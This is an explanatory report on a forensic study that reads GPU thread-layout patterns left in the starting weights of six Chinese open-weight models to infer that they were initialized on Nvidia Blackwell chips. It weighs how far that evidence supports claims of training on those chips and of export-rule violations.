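# What Blackwell initialization traces in Chinese AI models do and do not establish about export-rule violations

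## The finding, and the steps from a trace to a violation

On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a forensic study of AI models that anyone can download. Six of the models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, contain numerical patterns that match Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia data-center chips that require a US government license to export to China. The companies released these six models between April and November 2026. Their earlier models match Hopper, the previous generation.

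The patterns come from the first step in building a model, when software fills it with random-looking starting values in an order that depends on the chip. They are evidence about the hardware, but whether anyone broke export rules depends on where the chip went, who received it and what permission they had. Inferring a violation from the patterns takes several steps, any of which could fail.

The table sets each of the six models beside the latest model from the same company that matches Hopper.

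| Company | Latest model matching Hopper | Model matching Blackwell | Blackwell chip type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Apr 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Apr 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (Jan 2026) | Kimi K3 (Jul 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (Jan 2026) | Kimi K3.1-Pro (Nov 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
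| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (Apr 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (Jun 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (Aug 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (Oct 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |

The B200 and B300 have 148 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), Nvidia's name for its processor cores, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. The method distinguishes the two groups by this number, so the last column gives pairs of chips.

The six models may come from only five separate starts, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same random starting point as Kimi K3. Unemployment Labs thinks it may be K3 with further training. Moonshot built another model, Kimi K2.7-Code, on Hopper-era weights, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. The newest readable models from five other Chinese developers, Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun, all match Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on specialized AI chips, and DePue found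 no Nvidia pattern in it.

The H100 SXM, H200 and H800 are all Hopper chips and leave the same pattern, but US rules have treated them differently, so a move from Hopper to Blackwell does not establish a move from lawful chips to unlawful ones. The policy analyst Gregory Allen testified to the US House of Representatives in 2025 that Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 in China for about a year, until October 2023, but that the H100 had never been legally available there. Washington relaxed its restrictions on the H200 only in 2026, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). DeepSeek and Moonshot have said that they used H800s for the Hopper models they disclosed. The study lists no such disclosure for MiniMax or Ant Group.

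### Weights, starting values and licenses

A finished language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the long computation that adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good. Every weight needs a value before training can begin, and setting those values is called initialization. The values usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from one starting input, the seed. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that the same seed and settings give the same numbers every time, which engineers want so that they can rerun an experiment from the same point. Training changes most of the starting values but leaves some almost untouched, and an outsider can look for the generator's pattern in those.

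That is possible only because the four companies release their models as open weights, meaning they publish the file for anyone to run or examine. A developer that offers its model only through a website or a paid service keeps the file private, so this kind of study cannot examine it. Publishing the weights does not oblige a company to say how it made them. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* reports no recoverable public signal of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it analyzes. For those models, a pattern in the weights may be the only public evidence of the hardware used.

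The relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EAR can require a government license for an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or an in-country transfer, in which an item changes hands or purpose within a foreign country. Blackwell chips are subject to a license requirement for China, so a shipment with a license would be lawful. Press accounts usually call the chips "banned" there, which is fair shorthand for how the policy works in practice.

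### What Unemployment Labs claimed

Unemployment Labs claims that the four companies have gained access to Blackwell chips and are using them to create their models. "Access" could mean that a company owns the servers or that it rents computing time from a data center in another country.

The study's summary states that it makes no finding about where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls. According to the summary, the pattern reveals the hardware behind the starting values and makes it more likely, but does not prove, that Blackwell chips also did the training. The study names one other possible source of the pattern, specially configured hardware from Nvidia's competitor AMD. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. Exports of that hardware to China are also restricted.

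The study is not always this cautious. Its first main finding is that six models "read as Blackwell-trained", and its second is that Chinese labs started training on Blackwell fairly recently. The findings table is more exact, because its column heading refers to the chip each model "was started on". A reader who skimmed the bold type would take away the stronger claim that the models were trained on Blackwell.

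### How the press reported it

Many headlines made the stronger claim. Tom's Hardware's headline reported an allegation that the models "were trained using banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs", and the article described strong evidence that the chips had been used for training. Its opening called it an open secret that Blackwell hardware reaches China "physically or virtually". That phrase covers both a smuggled server and a remote login, which the law may treat very differently.

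*Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* (Barmann, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site SFist, quoted the study's caveat about training in full, but its headline had no caveat. The article also said that the companies had begun training on Nvidia's chips only between April and October 2026. Those months are when the models were released, not when they were trained, and the earlier models also came from Nvidia chips. The article then raised the possibility that a particular intermediary had gained illegal access to the Blackwell chips, but the weights contain no evidence for or against this.

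Benchmark.pl's *Zakazane chipy NVIDII trafiły do Chin?* (2026) asked, in Polish, whether banned Nvidia chips had reached China. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) added the question "How Did They Get There?", which implies that they had. But the summary under that headline suggested overseas data centers as a possible source of computing power, in which case the chips need not have entered China.

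The more careful accounts came from smaller outlets. In *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) first wrote that the companies likely use Blackwell, then distinguished the origin of the starting values from the later training and named the hardware's location as the main unresolved question. Antipov added that nobody had yet independently confirmed all of the findings. Owen likewise wrote that the finding does not show who owned the chips or that anyone broke export law.

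### The argument for a violation

The argument that some readers drew from the study, and that the study itself stops short of, has six premises:

1. A Blackwell chip generated the model's starting values.
2. Blackwell chips also did the training.
3. The chip was in China, or a company headquartered in China held it.
4. The law at the time required a license for that.
5. BIS had granted no such license.
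6. An identifiable person or company is legally responsible.

The argument for an export violation does not depend on training, although most of the headlines were about it. Suppose a trader ships one Blackwell server to China without the required license, and a laboratory there uses it for an afternoon to generate starting values. The shipment is a violation even if all the later training runs on Chinese chips. Now suppose a laboratory trains for three months on thousands of Blackwell chips that are lawfully located in another country and belong to someone else. There may be no violation, even though the laboratory uses Blackwell chips far more.

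The training premise does affect the estimated scale. Unemployment Labs estimates that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and that the largest of the clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million. DePue derived these figures from each model's size and the amount of training data, assuming that the chips that initialized a model also trained it. The ranges are wide, from 1,000 to 8,000 chips for Kimi K3 alone. Antipov reported higher estimates from the same investigation, about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and some 12,000 across five runs, and noted that DePue has little confidence in them. Without the training premise, explaining the pattern requires only enough chips to write the starting values. One unlicensed server and a cluster of 3,000 chips could both be violations, but they would have very different implications for how well the controls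 work.

Premise 3 joins two possibilities with an "or" because export rules can attach to a place or to a company. A destination rule depends on where the chip went. A headquarters test depends on where the company that receives the chip, or its ultimate parent, has its head office, so it can apply to a chip that never enters China. Neither rule easily covers remote users, who don't move or hold the chip. Remote use is a realistic possibility, since two days before the study appeared, China Money Network described Chinese firms renting Nvidia computing power in third countries, often in Southeast Asia.

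The premises also have to be true of the same hardware. The pattern in the weights points to a type of chip but doesn't identify the individual machine. A company could keep smuggled Blackwell servers in China and still have initialized a particular model on a rented machine abroad. The company would then have committed a violation, but the pattern in that model would not be evidence of it.

Officials and journalists had made allegations about custody well before November. In December 2025 Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a model on Blackwell chips smuggled into China. In February 2026 a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell, which Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) said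 "could represent a violation" of export controls. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. If those indicators included the starting values, DeepSeek did not remove them, since both V4 models released in April still carry the pattern. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reported that the US government alleged Moonshot had both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds.

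The officials and unnamed sources made allegations about who had the chips and how they got them, but, as Unemployment Labs points out, nobody had published technical evidence that Blackwell was involved at all. The study provides such evidence, but it doesn't show who held the chips. The allegations and the study make each other somewhat easier to believe. Still, the study cannot confirm a smuggling route, and an official's statement that DeepSeek has Blackwell chips in China does not establish which machine initialized V4-Flash.

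Premise 4 depends on dates that the weights do not contain. A model's release date gives only the latest possible date for its initialization. Initialization comes before months of training, and the chip must have reached its data center before that. The relevant law is the one in force when someone shipped the chip, handed it over or put it to a restricted use. The BIS interim final rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026, a week after DePue published, so it was not in force when the companies made any of the six models.

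According to the note under the study's findings table, no licenses "have been reported". Premise 5 is a stronger claim because it concerns what BIS did rather than what became public. Who was responsible is a separate question. A model carries its developer's name, but the party that broke the rules, if anyone did, could be an exporter, a reseller, a data-center operator or the developer itself. Even proof that a chip reached China unlawfully might not show who sent it.

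## How starting weights identify a chip, and how surely

The claim that Blackwell chips generated the starting values depends on one number for each model, the count of parallel threads that generated those values. This thread count differs between Hopper and Blackwell because the chips have different numbers of streaming multiprocessors (SMs). It can't be read directly from a published file, so DePue recovered it by trying trillions of combinations of seed and thread layout and checking which one best reproduced the traces of the original values that remained after training.

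### How the thread count decides where each number goes

All of these Nvidia chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU fills a large block of weights by dividing the work among threads, each of which runs the same short program on its own share of the positions. In PyTorch, the open-source software library the study examines, the random-looking numbers come from an algorithm called Philox. Philox computes each number from the seed, the thread's number and a count of the numbers that thread has already drawn. Each thread therefore has its own stream of numbers and never waits for another thread. According to Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, PyTorch uses Philox through cuRAND, Nvidia's library for random numbers.

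The threads write positions in turn. Thread A writes the first, thread B the second, and so on until every thread has written once. Thread A then writes the next position, using the second number in its stream. The table shows the first 12 positions for four threads and for three, with the same seed. "A2" means the second number in thread A's stream.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
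|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |

Thread A draws the same numbers either way, but its second number, A2, lands in position 5 with four threads and position 4 with three. The two rows match in positions 1 to 3 and would differ in every later position, however long the block was.

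If N threads do the work and positions are counted from zero, the number that thread t writes after k complete passes lands at position kN + t. With M threads, the same number lands at position kM + t. These positions are equal only if k(N − M) = 0, so when N and M differ, only numbers from the first pass (k = 0) stay in place. Two layouts therefore share only their first N or first M positions, whichever is fewer. The study's example compares 48 threads with 40, and Owen reports that only 6% of the values stay in the same place. Forty matching positions would be 6% of a row of about 650.

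A slightly wrong thread count is therefore no better than a badly wrong one. The SM counts of the B200 and GB200 differ by less than 3%, but their layouts have nothing in common after the first pass, so the method can separate them as clearly as it separates Hopper from Blackwell.

According to Owen's account of the study, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per SM when the block is large enough. That is the most one SM on these chips can hold at a time. Multiplying this by the number of SMs gives the thread counts.

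| Chips | SMs | Threads (SMs × 2,048) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Owen and Emergent both take these counts from the study, so their agreement does not independently confirm the counts. Anyone can look up the rule in PyTorch's public code. A version of PyTorch with a different rule would need a different table.

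Any of these chips would finish a block of fewer than 270,336 values, about a 520 by 520 grid, in one pass and produce the same result. Short lists of weights therefore can't show which chip was used. The main grids in a large language model have millions of values, so the shared first pass hardly matters there. In a table of 100,000 rows with 5,000 values each, the Hopper layout would agree with either Blackwell layout in about the first 54 rows and nowhere after that.

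### What training leaves of the starting values

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a table with one row of weights for each token, and training adjusts a row when its token appears in the training text. Developers often include spare rows for tokens they may need later. Emergent explains that if a token never appears in the text, its weights keep their starting values almost exactly. Some training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, but this scales the whole row by the same factor and so preserves its pattern. Spare rows often come at the end of the table, where the Hopper and Blackwell layouts differ.

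The number of such rows varies widely between models. Antipov reports that DePue tested 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but that only 13 had survived in Kimi K3. Even 13 rows provide more evidence than the number suggests, because each contains thousands of values that a candidate has to put in the right order.

Training changes most of a model's weights. According to the study, as Owen quotes it, the changed weights keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. Training adds many adjustments to each weight, and the starting value remains part of the total. Nobody could detect that part in a single weight, but it becomes detectable across millions.

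The usual measure is correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. If two lists of n numbers are unrelated, their correlation will typically differ from zero by about 1/√n by chance. A real correlation of r is therefore about r√n standard deviations above chance. With r = 0.01 and n = 100 million, that is 100 standard deviations, even though the starting values would account for only one ten-thousandth of the variation in the finished weights.

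Separate research supports the idea that initialization leaves lasting traces. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared small models patterned on Alibaba's Qwen before and after training on about 10 billion tokens of web text. A statistical test could match each trained model to its own starting point, at every checkpoint saved during training, and could distinguish models that began from different seeds. But the test used a different signature, based on how the models behave, and did not try to recover a thread layout. The training was also far shorter than that of leading commercial models, which typically involves trillions of tokens. The experiments make it less surprising that traces survive, but evidence that they survived in these six models has to come from the models themselves.

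### Searching for the seed and the layout

DePue did not know the seeds, so the search had to cover seeds and layouts together. According to Owen, the researchers choose a candidate seed and thread count, generate the starting values these would have produced, and compare them with the published weights. They keep the combination that best reproduces the surviving pattern. A correct seed with the wrong thread count puts the right numbers in the wrong places, so apart from the first pass it scores about as badly as a wrong seed.

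Unemployment Labs put the number of seed-and-layout combinations at roughly 6 trillion. There are far more layouts than the three thread counts in the table, because a large model is usually spread over many chips and each chip may fill only a slice of a block. The software may also use more than one random stream. NVIDIA's *core.tensor parallel.random*, a documentation page for one of its training libraries, describes a tracker that stores several generator states under different names, each started from its own seed. Nothing ties that library to the six models, but it shows why someone reconstructing a model's initialization cannot assume that one stream filled the whole file.

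The search is feasible because people tend to choose small seeds. The four in *Transformers Are Born Biased* were 42, 123, 1000 and 2000. PyTorch accepts 64-bit seeds, of which there are about 18 billion billion. A search of 6 trillion combinations would cover less than a millionth of that range, so it would almost certainly miss a seed drawn at random from it. The same search could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds with about 1,400 layouts each.

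Researchers had already recovered seeds by brute force in a related setting. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 start from random noise, and the reference software for that model draws its seeds from a limited range. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) tested the possible seeds against each finished image and chose the best fit. It identified the correct seed in all 1,000 trials, averaging about 85 seconds per image, and the correct seed fitted much better than the runner-up. The problem was easier in one respect, because the random numbers had not been followed by months of training.

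A search this wide can produce a false match, because some of the trillions of wrong combinations will fit the data fairly well by luck and the search is designed to find the best fit. DePue therefore kept some weights out of the search. After choosing the best seed and thread count, the researchers tested that combination, unchanged, on the held-out weights. A combination that had won by luck would usually score within two standard deviations of zero on them. The correct combination should keep working on any part of the model that the same process filled.

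### How far the matches stand above chance

The study reports its matches in sigma, or standard deviations above what unrelated numbers would give. It estimates that the best chance match among the 6 trillion combinations would reach about 8 sigma. The six models' best results range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and every individual test the study reports reaches at least 20.

The figure of 8 sigma is, if anything, generous. If the scores of wrong combinations follow a normal distribution, the highest of 6 trillion should be about 7.3 sigma, and the chance that any would reach 8 is less than 1%. The chance that any would reach 20 sigma is around 1 in 10^76.

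Such a probability can't be taken literally, because it assumes the statistical model is exactly right. Weights in a trained network are not fully independent, which could make the true spread of chance scores wider than the formula gives. Even if the true spread were twice as wide, the weakest of the six headline results would fall from 49 sigma to about 24, which is still three times the expected chance maximum.

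Higher scores mostly reflect more surviving weights. For weights that training left alone, the correlation is close to 1, so the score is about the square root of the number of values. One perfectly preserved row of 4,096 values would score 64 sigma. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 469 rows were each that long, a near-perfect match across all of them would score almost 1,386. A match at 1,385 sigma is not 28 times as certain as one at 49, because coincidence is not a serious explanation for either.

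A high score can also be evidence for the seed but not for the chip. The layouts for 132, 148 and 152 SMs are identical during the first pass, so testing only the first 270,336 values of a perfectly preserved block would give a match of about 520 sigma with the correct seed and any of the three layouts. The evidence for the chip type is the difference between the three layouts' scores, with the same seed, in positions where the layouts differ.

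A high sigma score, however large, cannot rule out a systematic mistake. If DePue had misunderstood how PyTorch assigns threads, or had matched an SM count to the wrong chip, the calculation could still produce a very high score for the wrong chip. Checking for such errors requires models whose hardware is known, or real chips.

### Known answers and real chips

The developers of 24 models in the study had publicly said what hardware they used, and the method's result matched in every case. One of these models is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and the method finds 152 SMs, the same as for Kimi K3.

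Twenty-four correct answers out of 24 is a good record, but the sample is small enough that, by the usual statistical standard, the true error rate could be as high as about 12%. The difficulty of the test also depends on the mix of chips. A method that always answered "Hopper" would do well on a list made up mostly of Hopper models, so the known Blackwell cases count for more. Nemotron-3 Ultra is useful for that reason, although the disclosure covers one phase of training and may not apply to initialization. DePue could also have known the answers while developing the method, which makes this a weaker test than a blind one.

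The results for other Chinese developers are some evidence against the opposite error, in which a faulty method finds Blackwell everywhere. Such a method should also have found Blackwell in the five other companies' newest models, but those match Hopper. It would also have been unlikely to produce the orderly change from Hopper to Blackwell within each of the four companies.

The tests on real chips are more direct. Antipov reports that DePue ran standard PyTorch on an Nvidia B300 and reproduced 461 of the 469 selected DeepSeek-V4-Flash rows with a correlation above 0.99. Of these, 445 matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. DePue also reproduced all 13 surviving Kimi K3 rows on a GB200, using the recovered seed.

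These runs test the assumptions behind the statistics. Given a seed and an ordinary PyTorch command, the B300 put the numbers where they appear in DeepSeek's published file. That would be very hard to explain if the rule about 2,048 threads per SM were wrong, or if DePue's simulation of PyTorch contained a serious bug. The H100 did not reproduce the placement, which shows that the rows come from a part of the model where the two chips' layouts differ.

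The study reports physical confirmation only for V4-Flash and K3. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, so the GB200 run gives its identification some indirect support. The identifications for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash are based on the search, the held-out weights and the evidence that the method works elsewhere.

### The AMD alternative

Reproducing a layout on a Blackwell chip does not show that only a Blackwell chip could have made it. Any device that runs 303,104 or 311,296 threads with the same generator and seed will put the numbers in the same places. The only other such device the study identified is AMD's MI300X, a data-center GPU.

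AMD's MI300X has 304 processing units, which at 2,048 threads each would give 622,592 threads and a different layout. But its owner can configure it to use only 148 or 152 units. Owen reports that the researchers tried this and confirmed that the chip then reproduces the same two layouts. Emergent's claim that the fingerprints are "consistent only with" Blackwell is too strong, and the same article later describes the AMD exception.

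AMD and Nvidia chips sometimes get slightly different results from one of the calculations involved, and the researchers used this difference to tell the two vendors apart. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they found 377 values where the vendors' results differ. The published weights match Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none. The other 14 match neither, which could happen if something altered those values slightly after initialization. If an AMD chip had written the weights, most of the 377 should match AMD's result, so this rules out the MI300X for V4-Flash.

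The same test could not settle the question for the other five models. It depends on differences so small that slight changes during training could erase them, although a layout can still be recognizable after much larger changes. For these five, the study argues that AMD chips are implausible because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster of them in an unusual way.

That argument is reasonable, but only the machine that prepared the starting values would need the unusual configuration, and a company could have trained the model elsewhere. The 152-unit layout, found in four of the five unresolved models, is also less odd than it looks. An MI300X has 304 units, so running it as two equal halves would put 152 in each. The 148-unit layout would require leaving 156 units idle for no obvious reason.

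The overall pattern is better evidence against AMD than the oddity of any one configuration. The traces in the newer models match exactly the two unit counts that Blackwell chips have, 148 and 152, and not 140, 160 or some other number that an AMD owner might have chosen. Moonshot's models include both. The small newer part of Kimi K2.7-Code has the 148-unit layout, and K3, which Moonshot posted six weeks later, has the 152-unit one. Moonshot could have produced both with two ordinary kinds of Nvidia server, whereas with AMD chips it would have needed two special configurations that each happened to match a different Nvidia product.

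DeepSeek similarly released V4-Flash and V4-Pro in the same month, and an Nvidia chip almost certainly initialized V4-Flash. DeepSeek could have used a partly disabled AMD chip for V4-Pro, but nothing in the evidence suggests it did. The AMD alternative seems very unlikely for all five models, though the evidence for V4-Flash is stronger, as the table shows.

| Model | Units in layout | Test on a real Blackwell chip | AMD alternative |
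|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 148 | 461 of 469 rows reproduced on a B300 | Excluded |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 152 | None reported | Very unlikely |
| Kimi K3 | 152 | 13 of 13 rows reproduced on a GB200 | Very unlikely |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | 152 | None reported, but same seed as K3 | Very unlikely |
| MiniMax-M3 | 148 | None reported | Very unlikely |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 152 | None reported | Very unlikely |

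### Chips it cannot separate and models it cannot read

Chips with the same number of SMs leave the same layout, so the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H200 or an H100 SXM, the version of the H100 that plugs into a server as a module. The B300 run did not rule out a B200 either, because a B200 should have reproduced V4-Flash's rows just as well.

The method cannot identify an individual chip either. DePue's B300 and whichever chip DeepSeek used produced the same values, bit for bit, so those values contain nothing specific to one machine.

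Identifying an individual GPU requires a different kind of test, run on the chip itself. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) describes an experiment on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through the cloud provider vast.ai. The experimenters ran the same function with two seeds, ten times per seed on each chip, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Results from the same chip were generally closer to one another than to results from other chips, although repeated runs on one chip occasionally varied a lot. All 24 H200s would leave the same layout in a model's starting weights. The test could help an inspector who has access to a machine, but it cannot identify a chip from a published model.

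A model may have no readable chip layout for several reasons. A developer might fill the weights on an ordinary central processor, or use software that computes each value from its position in the block rather than from a thread's stream. The seed might lie outside the range searched. The model might have no untouched rows, or training might have changed the rest too much for the correlation to show. A developer could also deliberately remove or imitate a trace.

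A negative result is therefore hard to interpret. LongCat-2.0 lacks an Nvidia pattern, which fits Meituan's account of its hardware, but Antipov points out that a missing fingerprint does not establish what hardware the developer used after initialization. A model initialized on a CPU and then trained entirely on Nvidia chips could also lack the pattern.

A positive result may apply to only part of a model. Someone who tested only the small newer part of Kimi K2.7-Code could easily conclude, wrongly, that the whole model was initialized on Blackwell. For the same reason, a match in the spare rows of a token table is stronger evidence about that table than about the rest of the model. Extending the conclusion to the whole model requires matches elsewhere in the file, or the assumption that the developer initialized everything in one job.

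### Independent checks

Antipov said on November 16, only four days after publication, that the findings still lacked full independent confirmation. DePue had put the test code and samples of the weights on GitHub, a site for sharing software, so that other specialists could repeat some of the experiments.

Finding the seeds took an enormous search, but checking them is much easier. Anyone with the recovered seed and layout can generate the starting values on a rented B300 and on an H100, then compare both sets with the published weights. For V4-Flash, this shouldn't require sophisticated statistics, because 445 rows should exactly match the values from one chip and not those from the other.

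Such a check would be more convincing if the replicators downloaded the models from the companies' own pages rather than relying only on DePue's samples. They could also choose which rows to examine, to address any worry that the 469 rows were unrepresentative. Models with few untouched rows would need a fuller replication, including the held-out test on weights that training had changed. A blind trial would improve on the 24 known answers. Someone could initialize and train small models on different chips, withhold the hardware records, and ask DePue to identify the chip used for each model.

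DePue has described the evidence more strongly in public than in the study. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) reproduces a post on X in which DePue announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell. The study's phrase, according to Owen, is "strongly suggestive" of initialization on Blackwell. A subheading in the PC Format article calls the findings merely circumstantial.

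The evidence that Blackwell initialized V4-Flash is close to "conclusive", provided the reported tests hold up when others repeat them. A B300 reproduced the rows, an H100 did not, and the arithmetic matches Nvidia's chips and not AMD's. The evidence that Blackwell initialized the other five models is strong, but it relies partly on the AMD explanation being implausible. DePue's word on X, "built", also covers the months of training that followed, which none of these tests examined.

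## Why starting a model on a chip is not the same as training it there

Even if Blackwell chips generated the starting values of all six models, other chips could have done the training. The weights are a file, so a company can create them on one machine and train them on another. Blackwell chips probably did at least part of the training for most of these models. The fingerprint records only the first step, so the evidence for this comes mainly from how developers normally work and what US officials have said.

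### Initialization, pretraining, post-training and serving

Pretraining follows initialization. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. It often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for users and does not change the weights.

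Initializing a model takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to pretrain it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical paper on its newest models, reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens of text. That pretraining takes about 10^25 arithmetic operations. Generating one pseudorandom number takes perhaps a hundred operations, so generating all of V4-Pro's starting values would take about 1.6 × 10^14, or one 60-billionth of the pretraining computation. The starting values for V4-Flash's 284 billion weights, at four bytes each, would fit in the memory of a single server with eight B200 chips. V4-Pro's would not fit, but the same server could generate them in pieces and save each piece to disk.

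Moving weights between machines is routine. In post-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate more than ten of them. It kept the specialists' weights in central storage and loaded them when needed. A company that can do this could easily start a model on one cluster and train it on another.

Later jobs can move to another manufacturer's chips. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that DeepSeek built V4 to serve users on Huawei's Ascend 950 and on chips from Cambricon, another Chinese company. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training all the weights of the V4 models on an Ascend SuperPOD, a large system of linked Huawei chips. If the spare rows stayed unchanged during that process, the resulting models would still carry the Blackwell pattern, even though their most recent training ran on Huawei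 chips.

### Why the starting chip probably did the training too

An engineer normally launches one program on the training cluster. The program builds the model, each chip initializes its share of the weights, and training begins. Initializing elsewhere means saving the weights, transferring them and loading them again. It saves almost no compute, because initialization takes little on any hardware, so a developer would need a particular reason to do it. For example, a company might create a model on a few Blackwell servers it keeps for testing new software, then move it to a larger cluster of older chips for the long training run.

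Among the 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, none of the method's readings disagreed with the disclosures. Disclosures usually name the chips used for training, whereas the method identifies the chip that generated the starting values. If developers often used different types of chip for the two jobs, some of the 24 readings should have disagreed.

The check has gaps. A developer could have started a model on an H200 and trained it on H800s, and the reading would still have matched the disclosed hardware. Some of the 24 models may also share a starting point, which would make them fewer than 24 independent tests. Developers that disclose their hardware may not be typical. The company most likely to start a model on one type of chip and train it on another is one with a few Blackwell chips and many Hopper chips, and it has more reason than most not to disclose its hardware.

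Nvidia named the GB200 for only one phase of training its own Nemotron-3 Ultra, so the model's value as evidence depends on which phase that was. If it was pretraining, Nemotron is a clear example of the same chip type starting a model and doing most of its training. If it was post-training, Nvidia has not said which chips did the pretraining, and the match between the trace and the disclosure is much less informative. Nemotron is therefore good evidence that the method can recognize a 152-SM chip, but weaker evidence that such a chip carries out the whole run.

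DeepSeek released its two V4 models in the same month, but their layouts differ. If its engineers had started both models on the same test server, the layouts should match. The difference is slight further evidence that each model started on the cluster assigned to train it, although DeepSeek could also have used two kinds of test server.

The inference about training is firmer for DeepSeek and Moonshot because it is also supported by allegations that don't rely on the fingerprint. The US official's allegation about DeepSeek and the one about Moonshot that Tom's Hardware reported both concerned training, not only initialization. Unemployment Labs mentions no earlier allegations about the companies behind MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash, so for those models the inference depends on the usual workflow and the record of the 24 disclosures.

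Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* provides evidence against the idea that a company started a model on Blackwell and did all the pretraining on Huawei hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, finds that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. It expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. This evidence doesn't help to decide between Blackwell and Hopper, since both are Nvidia chips.

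### Mixed fleets

A company with both Hopper and Blackwell chips could also divide the training between them. Using both in one tightly synchronized run is awkward because the faster chips repeatedly sit idle until the slower ones finish. Pretraining on one type and post-training on the other is much easier, because much of the computing in post-training goes into generating answers, which separate machines can do.

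If a mixed fleet had initialized the weights together, different slices of the model could carry different layouts, and tests on many parts of the file might reveal them. A fleet that became mixed only after initialization would leave no such sign. Сизов (2026) allows for this possibility in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, an article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The article first says that the models were trained on restricted Nvidia chips, but later adds that this need not mean Nvidia chips did all of the training.

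### Two Moonshot models that inherited their weights

Kimi K2.7-Code has a small part that matches Blackwell among Hopper-era weights. Moonshot probably took an existing model, added a new component on a Blackwell machine, and trained the result further. The trace would be the same whether Moonshot did all of that further training on Blackwell chips or created the component on one Blackwell server and went back to Hopper for everything else.

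K2.7-Code also shows how a model can have a Hopper fingerprint despite being trained on Blackwell. Without its new component, it would have matched Hopper throughout, even if it had been trained for months more on Blackwell chips. The newest models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun could also have had Blackwell training that left no trace, if their developers built them from older weights. Unemployment Labs calls those models "Hopper-trained", which goes beyond the evidence, as does calling the other six "Blackwell-trained". Its timeline of when Chinese companies moved to Blackwell shows when they began creating new weights on those chips, but they could have begun training on them earlier.

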